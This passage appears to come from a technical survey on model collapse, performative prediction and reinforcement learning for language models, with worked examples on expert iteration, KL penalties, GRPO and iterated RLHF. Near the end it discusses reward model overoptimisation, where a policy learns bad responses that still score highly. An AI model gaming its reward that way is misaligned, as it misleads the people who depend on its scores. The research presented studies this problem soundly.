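Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argue that it is unrealistic to assume each generation of data replaces the last, because data on the internet accumulate. They trained small language models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, on TinyStories, a dataset of simple children's stories. Each trained model generated a new dataset of the same size, and the next model was trained from scratch on either the new stories alone or all the stories so far. Test loss rose steadily when new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed the same or fell when the stories accumulated.

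The larger dataset explains only part of the difference. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues used equally large datasets made up entirely of the latest model's stories, performance still declined, though more slowly. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original TinyStories, so the "real" data in this experiment were also synthetic, but they helped because they came from outside the training loop.

For linear regression, one can calculate the effect exactly. If each round adds T examples with d features and noise variance σ², the first model's expected error is σ²d/(T − d − 1), and later models' expected errors are multiples of it.

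| Training data | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest outputs only, same amount each round | 10 | 100 | unbounded |
| Latest outputs only, growing amounts | 2.9 | 5.2 | unbounded |
| All data so far | 1.55 | 1.63 | 1.64 |

When data accumulate, round i supplies a fraction 1/i of the data, so its noise adds 1/i² to the squared error. These terms add up to at most π²/6, or about 1.64, no matter how many rounds there are.

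Because each addition is a small part of the pool, accumulation limits new errors but also slows the correction of old ones. Gerstgrasser and colleagues added no fresh real data, so their models could not correct the first model's error, which accounts for 1 of the final 1.64 in the table. A developer who wants to correct a bad starting model needs new outside data, and preferably a pool that gives old outputs little weight.

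### Larger language models

In *Break Step*, Liu and Han (2026) repeated the experiment on language models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, still far smaller than leading models. In each round, a model wrote continuations of Wikipedia passages, and the researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of the base model on 2,100 of them. They measured variety by the fraction of four-word sequences that were unique. For StableLM-2-1.6B, this fraction fell from 0.98 to 0.15 in three rounds.

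The cause was the random numbers used to pick tokens. The researchers generated the text with vLLM, a program for running language models. At each position in a text, vLLM draws a random number for every token in the vocabulary and picks the token with the highest ratio of probability to random number. The researchers had set one random seed for the whole batch, so every text received the same draws at the same position. A token with a very small draw could therefore be picked in many unrelated texts. Fine-tuning on those texts made the token more probable, and the same seed favoured it again in the next round.

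When Liu and Han gave each text its own seed, the fraction stayed at 0.999. Changing the shared seed every round kept it at 0.955. Across seven models from five families, the fraction fell to between 0.045 and 0.38 with a repeated shared seed but was at least 0.98 with separate seeds. So the rapid loss of variety came from repeating the same draws, not from training on the model's own outputs alone. With separate seeds, five of the eight models they tested drifted only slowly, while the other three became incoherent within three rounds, although their variety scores stayed high.

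The effect of the repeated seed persisted when the seed was no longer repeated. After three rounds, the most favoured phrase still opened 46% of StableLM-2-1.6B's texts when each text had its own seed. Liu and Han found signs of the same problem in the released data from a published experiment on Gemma-2-27B. Some of the rapid collapse that other researchers have reported may therefore be due to their sampling software.

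### When people choose which outputs survive

People rarely publish everything a model generates. Midjourney, for example, shows users four images for each request, and the dataset JourneyDB contains only images that users then chose to enlarge. Ferbach and colleagues model this by assuming that a user sees K outputs and picks each with a probability proportional to e^(r(x)), where r(x) now stands for the reward, or how much the user likes output x. If the next model trains only on the chosen outputs and K is large,

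pₜ₊₁(x) = pₜ(x) e^(r(x)) / E[e^(r)],

where the average is over outputs from pₜ.

Suppose a model produces two kinds of image, with rewards of 1 and 0, and 10% of its images are of the preferred kind. Each round multiplies the odds of the preferred kind by e, or about 2.72, so its share reaches 94% after five rounds. Choosing among fewer images slows this down, but the share still approaches 100%.

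Without selection, every model is stable when λ = 1, but with selection a model is stable only if all of its outputs have the same reward. Ferbach and colleagues proved that if the starting model gives positive probability to its highest-reward outputs, retraining converges to those outputs and preserves their relative proportions. For large K, t rounds of selection give the same distribution as maximising reward with a KL penalty of weight κ = 1/t, which connects this process to reinforcement learning.

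Adding real data limits how far selection can move the model. In the example, if half of each training set comes from the original distribution, where 10% of the data is the preferred kind, the preferred share settles at 34%. The real distribution is no longer stable, because selection moves the model away from it. Ferbach and colleagues proved that the average of e^(r) stays above its value for the real data, and that the model's divergence from the distribution that best fits the real data remains bounded.

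There also has to be enough real data to counteract the distortion in the generated data. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), attackers tampered with the preference labels on 20% of pairs of CIFAR-10 images, and adding a limited amount of real data did not protect the model.

### Preferences that follow the model

In these models, users' tastes stay fixed. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) instead lets tastes drift towards whatever the model currently produces. Without reference data, each possible output has a stable state in which the model produces only that output and users prefer it to all others. An output with a large enough initial advantage takes over completely, so the result depends on where the system started and not on any lasting preference.

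One experiment illustrated this with an image generator trained on CIFAR-10. In each round, the generator produced 10,000 images, and a simulated user selected 5,000 of them for further training. When the user initially preferred airplanes, the share of airplanes rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds. When the user initially preferred cats, cats became dominant. With 90% reference data, the classes stayed close to equal in both cases.

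The experiment is weak evidence about the effect of changing preferences. The user's preferences moved only 1% of the way towards the model's output in each round, so at least 82% of the initial preference remained after 20 rounds. Fixed preferences would have produced much the same takeover. At the selection strength that Wei and colleagues used, the theorem that guarantees a single stable state requires a synthetic share below about one in ten billion, but a share of 10% worked in practice.

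The composition of the reference data can matter as much as the amount. Wei and colleagues wanted to keep each of four classes above 8% of the output. All four fell below 8% when the reference data had equal numbers of every class and the synthetic share was 50%. When the reference data was chosen to favour those four classes, they all stayed above 8%, even with a synthetic share of 67%.

### What carries over to reinforcement learning

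A language model in reinforcement learning may train entirely on its own rollouts, but its grader still supplies outside information. *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024) reports that either fresh real data or a verifier that selects among synthetic outputs can prevent degradation. It states that no method known at the time had prevented degradation without outside knowledge.

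A grader anchors only what it measures. Suppose it rewards correct answers, and 80% of a model's correct answers initially open with a compliment. If the compliment doesn't affect the reward, the result on original proportions implies that selecting for correctness leaves the share at 80%. With finite samples, however, the share drifts at random. If nothing pulls it back, it eventually reaches 0% or 100%, with an 80% chance of reaching 100%, so compliments could become universal even though they never increased the reward. In a neural network, the same parameters affect both correctness and compliments, so training for correctness may also push the share of compliments consistently up or down.

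Biases can also grow while the general quality of the text does not decline. The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which political bias increased over rounds of self-training even though the researchers had controlled model collapse. A KL penalty limits such changes by keeping the model close to a reference copy. But if that copy is the starting model, the penalty also preserves its existing tendencies, which training on human text could correct.

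## Is on-policy reinforcement learning a case of performative prediction?

Formally, on-policy reinforcement learning is a case of performative prediction, and the reverse also holds. Perdomo and colleagues point out that a policy affects which states and actions appear in the data, so it has a distribution map like any other deployed model. Retraining is therefore a form of off-policy learning, in which a developer collects a batch of data under one policy and finds the best policy for that batch.

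They also note that any performative problem can be recast as reinforcement learning. In Kehrenberg and colleagues' version, each choice of model is an action, the distribution map is the environment's response, and the risk takes the place of the reward. But Perdomo and colleagues warn that such a broad framework loses much of what makes performative problems tractable. For example, a general-purpose reinforcement learning algorithm may use only the risk and not the data that each deployment reveals.

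Treating a language model's training run as performative prediction loses less, but what follows from it depends on the choice of loss.

### The distribution map of a training run

Let a data point z consist of a prompt x, the model's response y and the reward R. Its probability under the model θ is

p_θ(z) = P(x) · π_θ(y | x) · P(R | x, y).

The prompts come from a fixed pool, the model writes the responses, and the grader stays the same throughout training. D(θ) is the resulting distribution, and sampling and grading one response amounts to one draw from it. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum in which only the middle term contains θ, so the score function is

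∇log p_θ(z) = ∇log π_θ(y | x).

A lender has to estimate the corresponding function for borrowers, but the developer of a language model can calculate it exactly. The training software can differentiate the log-probability of any response with respect to every parameter. The developer needs sampling only to estimate averages over all possible responses.

The same formula works for a model that uses tools over many steps. Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, write the probability of a whole trajectory as a product of the policy's choices and the environment's responses, and the environment's factors don't contain the policy's parameters θ. This requires an action's consequences to have the same probabilities whichever policy chose it. Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, study the case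 in which the rewards and the environment change with the policy.

### If the loss is minus the reward

The obvious choice of loss is ℓ(z; θ) = −R. This loss doesn't depend on θ once the data are fixed, so every θ has the same decoupled risk, −J(φ), on data generated by φ. All models therefore tie for the best fit, and every model is performatively stable, including an untrained one. Perdomo and colleagues' definition of retraining breaks ties arbitrarily, so retraining could return any model.

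The performative risk, on the other hand, is −J(θ), so the performatively optimal model is the one with the highest average reward. Of the two terms in the gradient of the performative risk, the fit term is zero, and the shift term is

∇PR(θ) = −E[R ∇log π_θ(y | x)] = −∇J(θ).

The REINFORCE update is a step down this gradient. In Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's terms, all of the improvement comes from steering and none from learning. Steering was questionable when the data described borrowers, but here the data are the model's own answers, which training is meant to change.

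Leaving out the shift term can cause bugs. The KL penalty is the average of log(π_θ/π_ref) over the model's own responses, where π_ref is the reference model. A programmer might estimate this average from a batch of samples and differentiate the estimate like any other loss. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) identifies several open-source releases that do this and shows that it usually gives the wrong gradient, so training doesn't enforce the penalty.

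The mistake is to treat the sampled responses as fixed data when differentiating, which computes only the fit term. For the simplest estimate, the fit term is the average of ∇log π_θ, which is zero because probabilities sum to 1. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) proves that half the squared log-ratio gives the correct gradient if the rollouts are fresh. The derivative of this squared term is log(π_θ/π_ref) ∇log π_θ, which is the missing shift term.

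### If the loss is reward-weighted log-likelihood

Many developers instead fine-tune a model on its own successful responses. The corresponding loss is

ℓ(z; θ) = −R log π_θ(y | x), with R ≥ 0.

This loss does contain θ, and its average gradient on the current model's own data is −E[R ∇log π_θ(y | x)], the same vector as before. The policy-gradient step is therefore a step of gradient descent on the performative risk with the first loss, and a step of repeated gradient descent with this one. Subtracting a fixed baseline from the reward doesn't change the average step, again because the score function averages to zero.

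To find the result of full retraining, take a single prompt and let π_old be the model that generated the data, with average reward J_old. Define a new distribution

π⁺(y) = π_old(y) R(y) / J_old.

The average loss of a candidate π is then −J_old Σ π⁺(y) log π(y). For a given π⁺, this loss is lowest when π = π⁺, so a flexible enough model's new probabilities are proportional to the old probability times the reward. Ghosh, Machado and Le Roux (2020), in *An operator view of policy gradient methods*, showed that REINFORCE takes one gradient step towards this distribution, while full retraining reaches it.

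If the reward is 1 for correct responses and 0 for the rest, full retraining is a form of *expert iteration*. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) describes expert iteration as alternating between producing better samples, for instance by selecting among many, and training the model to imitate them. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) used it for eight rounds, each time fine-tuning from scratch on rollouts that had earned a positive reward. It added each round's successes to those from earlier rounds, so its training data came from a mixture of past models.

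Other algorithms multiply the old probability by an exponential of the reward instead, as *Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces* (2021) explains. Ferbach and colleagues derived the same rule for users who choose among a model's outputs.

Under this second loss, the performative optimum is useless. The performative risk is −Σ π(y) R(y) log π(y), which is never negative and is zero for any model that always gives the same answer, right or wrong. Stability is therefore more informative than optimality for this loss, and the reverse is true for the first loss.

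### A prompt with three possible answers

Suppose answers A and B are correct and each earn a reward of 1, while C is wrong and earns 0. The model gives them with probabilities 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, so its average reward is 0.6. Expert iteration drops C and divides the probabilities of A and B by 0.6. The new probabilities are 0.833, 0.167 and 0, and another round doesn't change them.

To compute the policy gradient, we give each answer its own parameter and make the answer's probability proportional to e raised to that parameter, which is called a *softmax*. The derivative of the average reward J with respect to the parameter for answer y is then π(y)(R(y) − J), which is 0.2 for A, 0.04 for B and −0.24 for C.

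| Answer | Reward | Start | Expert iteration, one round | Policy gradient, one step with η = 1 | Policy gradient, small steps until C reaches 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.500 | 0.833 | 0.593 | 0.96 |
| B | 1 | 0.100 | 0.167 | 0.101 | 0.03 |
| C | 0 | 0.400 | 0 | 0.306 | 0.01 |

Expert iteration keeps the ratio of A to B at 5 to 1. Under the policy gradient, the parameter for A rises five times as fast as the one for B, because the model gives A five times as often as B. The ratio therefore grows, and B eventually becomes rarer than it was at the start, although it is always correct. This calculation has no sampling noise, so the drift comes entirely from the average update.

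### Why there are many fixed points

Ghosh and colleagues derived a formula for how much one exact round of reward-weighted retraining improves the average reward:

J_new = J_old (1 + Var(R)/J_old²).

In the example, the variance of the reward is 0.24 and J_old² is 0.36, so the average reward rises from 0.6 to 1. The average reward stops rising exactly when the variance is zero, meaning every answer the model still gives earns the same reward. Those answers can occur in any proportions. If the model had started with probabilities of 0.1 for A and 0.5 for B, expert iteration would have ended at 0.167 and 0.833, and that model would be just as stable.

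The softmax policy gradient is zero under the same condition, since π(y)(R(y) − J) is zero for every answer only if each answer has either zero probability or exactly the average reward. The two methods therefore have the same fixed points, but they can approach different ones from the same starting point.

Some of these fixed points are poor. A model whose answers all earn 0.5 doesn't change, even if an answer it never gives would earn 1, because multiplying a probability of zero by any reward leaves it at zero. If the model gives the better answer once in 1,000 attempts, each exact round doubles the odds of that answer, which makes up about half of all answers after ten rounds. A model whose answers all earn nothing is also stuck, since it has no successes to imitate.

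The contraction theorem doesn't guarantee a single stable model here because its strong convexity assumption fails. When R = 0, the loss is zero for every θ and has no curvature, so γ = 0 and no positive sensitivity ε satisfies εβ < γ. Even with correct answers, the loss still isn't strongly convex, because adding the same number to every softmax parameter changes neither the probabilities nor the loss.

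A developer can add the missing curvature, but doing so may greatly reduce reward. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* does this for a small router that decides whether a frozen language model answers each question in a fast or a slow mode. The router picks a mode five times per question, and the mode behind the best-scoring response becomes the label for training the next router. A quadratic penalty on the router's parameters makes the loss strongly convex, and some random routing gives each mode at least a 10% chance of being picked.

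On GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, the slow mode had an average utility of 0.71, compared with 0.11 for the fast mode. Yet the stable router chose the slow mode only 56% of the time. Its average utility was 0.45, compared with 0.41 for choosing at random, so it achieved only about an eighth of the improvement over random choice that always using the slow mode would have given.

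### What a KL penalty changes

A KL penalty can also produce a single solution, without forcing the model to keep giving wrong answers frequently. The objective becomes the average reward minus κ times the model's KL divergence from a fixed reference model. *When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) studies this objective for right-or-wrong rewards, a softmax policy, and a reference model that gives every response a positive probability.

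Suppose that we can set the probability of each response freely, which is called the *tabular* case. Let

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) e^(R(y)/κ) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the objective gives

J(π) − κ KL(π ‖ π_ref) = κ log Z − κ KL(π ‖ π\*).

The first term on the right doesn't depend on π, and the KL divergence in the second is zero only when π = π\*. The optimum is therefore unique, whatever the initial model.

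If the reference in the three-answer example is the starting model, the optimum with κ = 0.5 gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.764, 0.153 and 0.083. With κ = 0.001, the value DeepSeek used, C almost disappears, and A and B have probabilities of 0.833 and 0.167. In both cases the ratio of A to B is 5 to 1, as in the reference model. The reward doesn't distinguish between A and B, so the penalty alone determines their ratio, however small κ is.

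A small penalty has only a weak effect, though. Suppose the policy gradient has already moved the two correct answers to 97% and 3%. With κ = 0.001, returning to the optimal ratio would raise the objective by only about 0.0001, on a scale where a correct answer scores 1. Sampling noise in a real run could easily hide such a small difference, so training may not get close to the optimum even though it is unique.

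The argument also applies only to the tabular case. A neural network may be unable to represent π\* exactly, and the objective isn't concave in its weights, so training may stop at a different policy. According to Belomestny and colleagues, KL penalties often improve stability and make convergence easier to analyse, but these benefits don't guarantee a single solution.

GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation. If answers are scored as right or wrong and the success rate is p, a right answer's advantage exceeds a wrong answer's by 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is about 2 when p = 0.6 and about 10 when p = 0.99. The same κ therefore restrains the model less as it approaches perfect accuracy. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) analyses GRPO as a sequence of policies, each of which depends on the previous policy's success rate as well as on the reference model. Because the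 penalised objective changes as the model improves, the proof above, which holds the rewards fixed, does not apply to GRPO.

### Where real training departs from this picture

Most large training runs fall between repeated gradient descent and full retraining. As *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, they typically collect a batch of rollouts from a fixed copy of the model and then make several updates on that batch, as DeepSeek did.

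GRPO and its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), use *clipping* to limit how far the model drifts from that copy. They divide each token's current probability by its probability when the batch was sampled. A sampled token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the update once this ratio exceeds a limit such as 1.2, and one with a negative advantage stops contributing once the ratio falls below a corresponding lower limit. If each answer in the example were a single token, the samples of B could raise B's probability from 10% to about 12% before they stopped contributing, although updates from other samples might still change it.

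Clipping also affects which fixed point the model approaches. Ghosh and colleagues show that if one removed the clipping from PPO with a bonus for varied output and optimised fully on each batch, the target probabilities would depend only on the rewards, so A and B would get equal shares. Expert iteration preserves their original ratio, and the softmax policy gradient exaggerates it. The final proportions of equally good answers can thus depend on the algorithm as well as the data.

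Rollouts may also lag the current model by much more than one batch. Generating text uses the most computing resources of any part of reinforcement learning for language models, according to *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026), and waiting for the longest responses leaves machines idle. Many systems therefore keep generating while the model trains, so the data come from a mixture of D(θ) for several earlier values of θ. This resembles the lazy deployment of a lender's model, except that the copies of the model that generate the text keep changing too.

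The developer knows the probability of each response under both the old and the new model, so they can correct for the delay by weighting each rollout by its new probability divided by its old one. A lender generally can't do this with old loan records. With this weighting, though, a response that has become 20 times as likely since the model wrote it counts 20 times, and a few such rollouts can dominate an update. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) identifies these large ratios as a source of noisy gradients.

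In experiments with several models, *GAC* (2026) found that GRPO got steadily worse as its rollouts became staler and collapsed at 32, the highest of the four staleness settings. At a setting of 16, Qwen3-8B trained with the paper's own method, which controls how successive gradients align, averaged 53.7% on seven reasoning benchmarks, compared with 53.8% for GRPO on fresh rollouts. Existing methods for stale data scored 4 to 5 points lower.

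Discarding the stalest rollouts is simpler, but it can bias the data. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) warns that this may disproportionately remove harder problems, because their responses take longer to generate and the model has been updated by the time they are finished. The mix of prompts in the training data then depends on the length of the model's answers, and therefore on θ, so P(x) is no longer fixed and ∇log π_θ(y | x) is no longer the complete score function.

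## What changes when the reward or environment also responds to the policy?

When developers discard stale rollouts, the policy changes the mix of prompts by accident. Many systems have a larger loop of this kind, in which the policy changes the rules that produce prompts, rewards or next states, as well as its own samples. If the subscript θ marks everything that depends on the policy, the probability of a rollout becomes

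p_θ(z) = P_θ(x) · π_θ(y | x) · P_θ(R | x, y).

The developer still knows the middle factor exactly but usually has to estimate how the other two respond to the policy. Without those estimates, it is also harder to tell what a single rollout caused.

A developer might train only on questions that the model currently gets right between 20% and 80% of the time. Questions leave the pool as the model gets better at them, so P_θ(x) changes during training. Chatbot users may learn to phrase their requests differently, which changes their next messages and their ratings. Rewards also change when they come from a *reward model*, a network trained to predict which of two responses a person would prefer. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), developers of production systems usually keep updating this model and its preference data after first training it.

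The reward can come from the policy itself. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a method in which the reward for a response is its log-probability under the current policy. If the model fits its target exactly, each round squares the old probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1. The model from the last section starts by giving answers A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. After four rounds, it gives A 97% of the time. A is correct, but if A and C had started with each other's probabilities, the model would give C, a wrong answer, 97% of the time.

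If the reward for a given response depends on the policy, the product rule adds a term to the policy gradient:

∇J(θ) = E[R_θ ∇log π_θ(y | x)] + E[∇R_θ(x, y)].

Ordinary reinforcement learning uses only the first term. That term is the whole gradient when the grader is fixed, but it omits part of the policy's effect on its own data when the reward or environment also responds to the policy.

### Policies that are optimal in the environment they induce

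Mandal and colleagues give an example where the missing term matters. A policy chooses action a with probability θ and action b otherwise. The reward is 1/2 − εθ for a and 1/2 + εθ for b. For instance, a music app might choose between unfamiliar songs (a) and familiar ones (b). As it plays more unfamiliar songs, listeners enjoy each of them less and the familiar ones more.

Whenever θ is above 0, b earns more than a, so a learner that treats the rewards as fixed reduces θ to 0. At θ = 0, both actions earn 1/2, so the policy is stable. But the average reward is 1/2 + εθ − 2εθ², which is highest at θ = 1/4. With ε = 0.2, the optimal policy earns 0.525 and the stable policy earns 0.5. At θ = 0.1, the ordinary policy gradient is −0.04, while the true slope of the average reward is 0.12, so training lowers θ when raising it would increase the average reward.

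The general framework is a Markov decision process, in which a policy observes a state, picks an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. Deploying a policy π produces an environment M(π) with its own rewards and probabilities of moving between states. Let V_M(π′) be the expected total reward of a policy π′ in an environment M, where a reward k steps ahead is multiplied by ν^k. The discount factor ν is below 1, and N = 1/(1 − ν) is roughly the number of steps ahead that matter for planning, or 10 steps for ν = 0.9. A policy π is performatively stable if no other policy has a higher value in M(π). It is performatively optimal if it maximizes V_{M(π)}(π), the value of a policy in the environment it produces.

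To analyse retraining, Mandal and colleagues describe each policy by its *occupancy* d(s, a), the expected discounted number of times it takes action a in state s. The total reward is linear in d and so has no curvature, but subtracting a penalty (γ/2)‖d‖² provides it. If the rewards change by at most ε_r and the transition probabilities by at most ε_p per unit change in occupancy, retraining converges to a stable solution of the penalised problem when

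γ > 12 S^(3/2) (2ε_r + 5Sε_p) N⁴,

where S is the number of states. Perdomo and colleagues' proof doesn't carry over directly. When the transitions change, so does the set of occupancies that any policy can achieve, and each round has different constraints. Mandal and colleagues get around this by working with the dual problem, which has no such moving constraints.

The condition is very strict. With 10 states, 4 actions, ν = 0.9 and both sensitivities equal to 0.001, γ has to exceed about 197,000. The total reward is at most 10 if each reward is at most 1, while the penalty is at least 240,000 for every policy. The policy covered by the guarantee would therefore spread its visits as evenly as possible, and the rewards would have almost no effect on it.

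Much smaller penalties worked in simulation. In Mandal and colleagues' gridworld, one agent steers a shared actor towards a goal, and other agents can override its moves. With γ = 1, retraining converged when the other agents responded smoothly to the first agent's policy, but not when they responded very sharply to small differences in value. Even with a fairly smooth response, retraining converged only if the penalty was large enough.

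Finite data are a bigger problem here than in prediction. A bank can calculate how any candidate model would have scored the applicants on file, but a policy's records contain nothing about states the policy never reached. The finite-sample guarantee therefore assumes that the deployed policy already takes, often enough, every action the best policy for the new environment would take.

### Users who adapt gradually

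So far, the environment has responded to each policy immediately. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2024) models an environment that depends on both the current policy and the previous environment, as when chatbot users slowly get used to a new version. If the developer keeps the same policy in place, the environment approaches a limit. A policy is stable if it is optimal in the limiting environment it produces.

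Suppose users close a fifth of the remaining gap to their long-run behaviour each week. A developer who retrains weekly always learns from people who are still reacting to earlier versions. If the developer instead keeps each policy for ten weeks before retraining, only 11% of the gap is left by then. Rank and colleagues prove that both schedules converge with a large enough penalty. If the environment responds only weakly to the policy, waiting allows a smaller penalty, so the resulting policy can follow the rewards more closely.

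Waiting normally wastes the data from the earlier weeks. Rank and colleagues' own method trains on several weeks of data at once, which helps most when the environment changes slowly. If 95% of the gap remains after each round, ten deployments per retraining cut the number of samples needed from each deployment to less than a sixth, ignoring constants. The method also converged fastest in their simulations.

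### Searching for the optimal policy

These methods all aim for stability. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) presents a method that aims for the optimum instead, by measuring the slope that ordinary training gets wrong. In the music example at θ = 0.1, the app could deploy θ = 0.05 and θ = 0.15 and observe average rewards of 0.509 and 0.521. Dividing the difference by 0.1 gives the true slope of 0.12, without a model of how listeners respond. For larger problems, the method perturbs the policy in many random directions.

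Following this slope could still lead to a policy that is better only than similar policies. Chen and Huang rule this out by adding a bonus for varied actions. If the bonus is strong enough relative to the environment's response, and every policy visits every state often enough, then any policy where the slope is zero is optimal for the reward plus the bonus. The number of policy evaluations grows as the fourth power of the desired accuracy, so halving the error takes about 16 times as many. Each evaluation requires deploying a slightly different policy and seeing how the environment responds, which is feasible in a simulator but difficult with real users.

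### Local and global stability

These results require the environment to respond smoothly. In prediction, Farina and Perdomo removed that requirement by letting the developer choose among models at random. Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, shows that choosing among policies at random also works for a weak kind of stability but can fail for the usual kind.

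At the start of each episode, the learner draws a policy π from a mixture μ, and the environment responds to the policy drawn. The *global gap* of the mixture is

max E[V_{M(π)}(π′)] − E[V_{M(π)}(π)], with π drawn from μ,

where the maximum is over rival policies π′. A mixture is globally stable if this gap is zero, which is the definition of a stable mixture in prediction with value in place of loss.

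To define the *local gap*, let Q(s, a) be the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and following π afterwards. At each state, we can compute how much the rival's choice of action would gain over π's:

Δ(s) = Σ (π′(a | s) − π(a | s)) Q(s, a), summed over actions a.

The rival's total advantage is the sum of Δ(s) over all states, weighted by how often the *rival* would visit each one. The local gap instead weights Δ(s) by how often the *deployed* policy visits each state, so it measures how fast the value would rise if each policy in the mixture moved slightly towards the rival. For a single policy, a local gap of zero is the policy version of Li and Wai's stationary stability.

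A simple algorithm makes the local gap as small as we like in any environment, including one that reacts abruptly. After each deployment, it multiplies the probability of action a in state s by e^(η d(s) Q(s, a)), where d(s) is now the share of discounted visits that go to s, and rescales. After T deployments, an equal mixture of all the policies has a local gap of at most

N² √(S ln A / (2T)),

where A is the number of actions. With 10 states, 4 actions and ν = 0.9, it takes about 69,000 deployments to guarantee a gap of 1, which is a tenth of the highest possible total reward.

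This argument doesn't extend to the global gap because of the factor d(s). How often the learner's own policy visits each state is known, so the update can include those frequencies. The global gap depends instead on how often a rival would have visited each state, and those frequencies change from round to round when transitions respond to the policy. An environment can send the rival to a state mainly in the rounds when the rival's choice there is good.

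### The survival chain

Mandal's counterexample, which Anthropic's model Fable 5 generated, is a chain of H stages. At each stage, the policy picks action 1 or 2. In environment A, action 1 is safe and action 2 ends the run with probability q. In environment B, the roles are reversed. A run that survives every stage earns a reward of 1 per step from then on, and any other run earns nothing. Once the learner deploys a policy, the environment becomes whichever of A and B that policy survives less often.

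Suppose q = 0.5, and the learner mixes two policies equally. One picks action 1 slightly more than half the time at every stage, and the other slightly less. The first policy gets environment B and the second gets environment A, so each environment occurs half the time, and both actions are equally safe on average at any one stage. Changing the choice at a single stage gains almost nothing, and the local gap goes to zero as both policies' probabilities of picking action 1 approach 50%.

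A rival that picks action 1 at every stage always survives in environment A, but survives with probability 0.5^H in environment B.

| Stages H | Mixture survives | Rival survives, on average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.563 | 0.625 | 0.063 |
| 5 | 0.237 | 0.516 | 0.278 |
| 10 | 0.056 | 0.500 | 0.444 |

The mixture makes a new, nearly random choice at every stage, so it risks failure at each one. The rival is either right at every stage or wrong at every stage, so it succeeds half the time. With only one stage, the two do not differ.

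No other mixture does better. Because the environment is the worse of the two cases for the policy, any policy survives with probability at most (1 − q/2)^H. In either environment, the two rivals that always pick action 1 or always pick action 2 survive with average probability (1 + (1 − q)^H)/2. So at least one of them has a survival probability that exceeds any given mixture's by at least the difference in the table. The global gap is this difference times the value of surviving, ν^H N. For five stages and ν = 0.9, the gap is 0.278 × 5.9, or about 1.64.

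In prediction, a stable mixture of models exists for any distribution map as long as a no-regret algorithm exists for the loss. In reinforcement learning, an alternative policy's earlier actions affect which states it reaches later, so an environment that responds to the deployed policy can make every mixture of policies unstable.

### How far the transitions can move

The global gap is easier to control if the transitions never move far. Suppose that for every state and action, the probabilities of the next state always stay within a total distance ε_P of some fixed reference. They may jump within that range, and the rewards may respond in any way at all. If the algorithm leaves out the factor d(s), its mixture then has a global gap of at most

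N² √(ln A / (2T)) + νε_P N³.

The first term goes to zero with more deployments, but the second remains. For ν = 0.9 and ε_P = 0.001, the second term is 0.9, out of a highest possible total reward of 10. For ε_P = 0.01, it is 9, so the guarantee is almost worthless.

Mandal proves a floor of νε_P N/8 and calls a floor proportional to ε_P unavoidable, but the proof covers only learners that see just their own trajectories and have at most K/(24ε_P²) of them, where K ≥ 20 is the number of actions. When N = 10, the proven floor is 1/800 of the upper bound. For learners with unlimited data, the survival chain gives a floor that shrinks as ε_P².

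When a language model answers a fixed set of prompts, the state is the text so far, and adding a given token always leads to the same next state. If only the grader responds to the policy, ε_P is zero and the floor disappears. In a conversation, users' replies are part of the transitions, so users who adapt can bring the floor back. But the algorithm stores separate probabilities for every state, which is impossible for text, so there is no practical guarantee even when only the grader responds.

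### Retraining the reward model on the policy's outputs

The most common responsive grader is a reward model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, the developer trains a reward model on their choices, and the policy learns to score highly on it. As the policy changes, it produces responses unlike those the reward model was trained on, and it may learn to produce bad responses that score well. In *iterated* RLHF, the developer collects new comparisons of the latest policy's responses, retrains the reward model, and repeats the process.

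Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested how well this works over four iterations. Their policy had 410 million parameters and their reward models had 70 or 160 million. They replaced human labellers with a 7-billion-parameter reward model so they could measure how much of the policy's apparent improvement was real. Each iteration used comparisons on 1,000 instructions, followed by 6,000 steps of PPO with a KL penalty of weight κ = 0.0001. They ran most configurations with eight random seeds.

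The gap between the small reward model's scores and the large one's narrowed with each iteration, although the gains levelled off after about three. In the first iteration, the true score fell below zero once the policy's KL divergence from its starting point passed about 200. By the fourth iteration, the score stayed positive at that distance, as long as each iteration restarted from the original policy. Some overoptimisation remained in every configuration.

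The two choices that mattered most were which comparisons to train the reward model on and where to start the policy in each iteration. Training on the comparisons from all iterations worked better than using only the latest ones or a fixed-size sample. This resembles follow the leader, which stabilised the school's forecasts by refitting to all past data, though here the larger dataset alone may explain the benefit. When each iteration continued from the previous policy, the average true score didn't rise above zero in the third and fourth iterations. A policy that continues this way carries over what it learned from earlier, worse reward models, whereas one that restarts from the same point depends only on the current reward model.

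In an appendix, Wolf and colleagues treat this loop as performative prediction, with the reward model as the deployed model. The distribution map takes a reward model to the distribution of responses from the policy optimised against it. They argue that this map is generally not ε-sensitive, because a small change in the reward model can greatly change the optimal policy, so the contraction theorem doesn't guarantee convergence.

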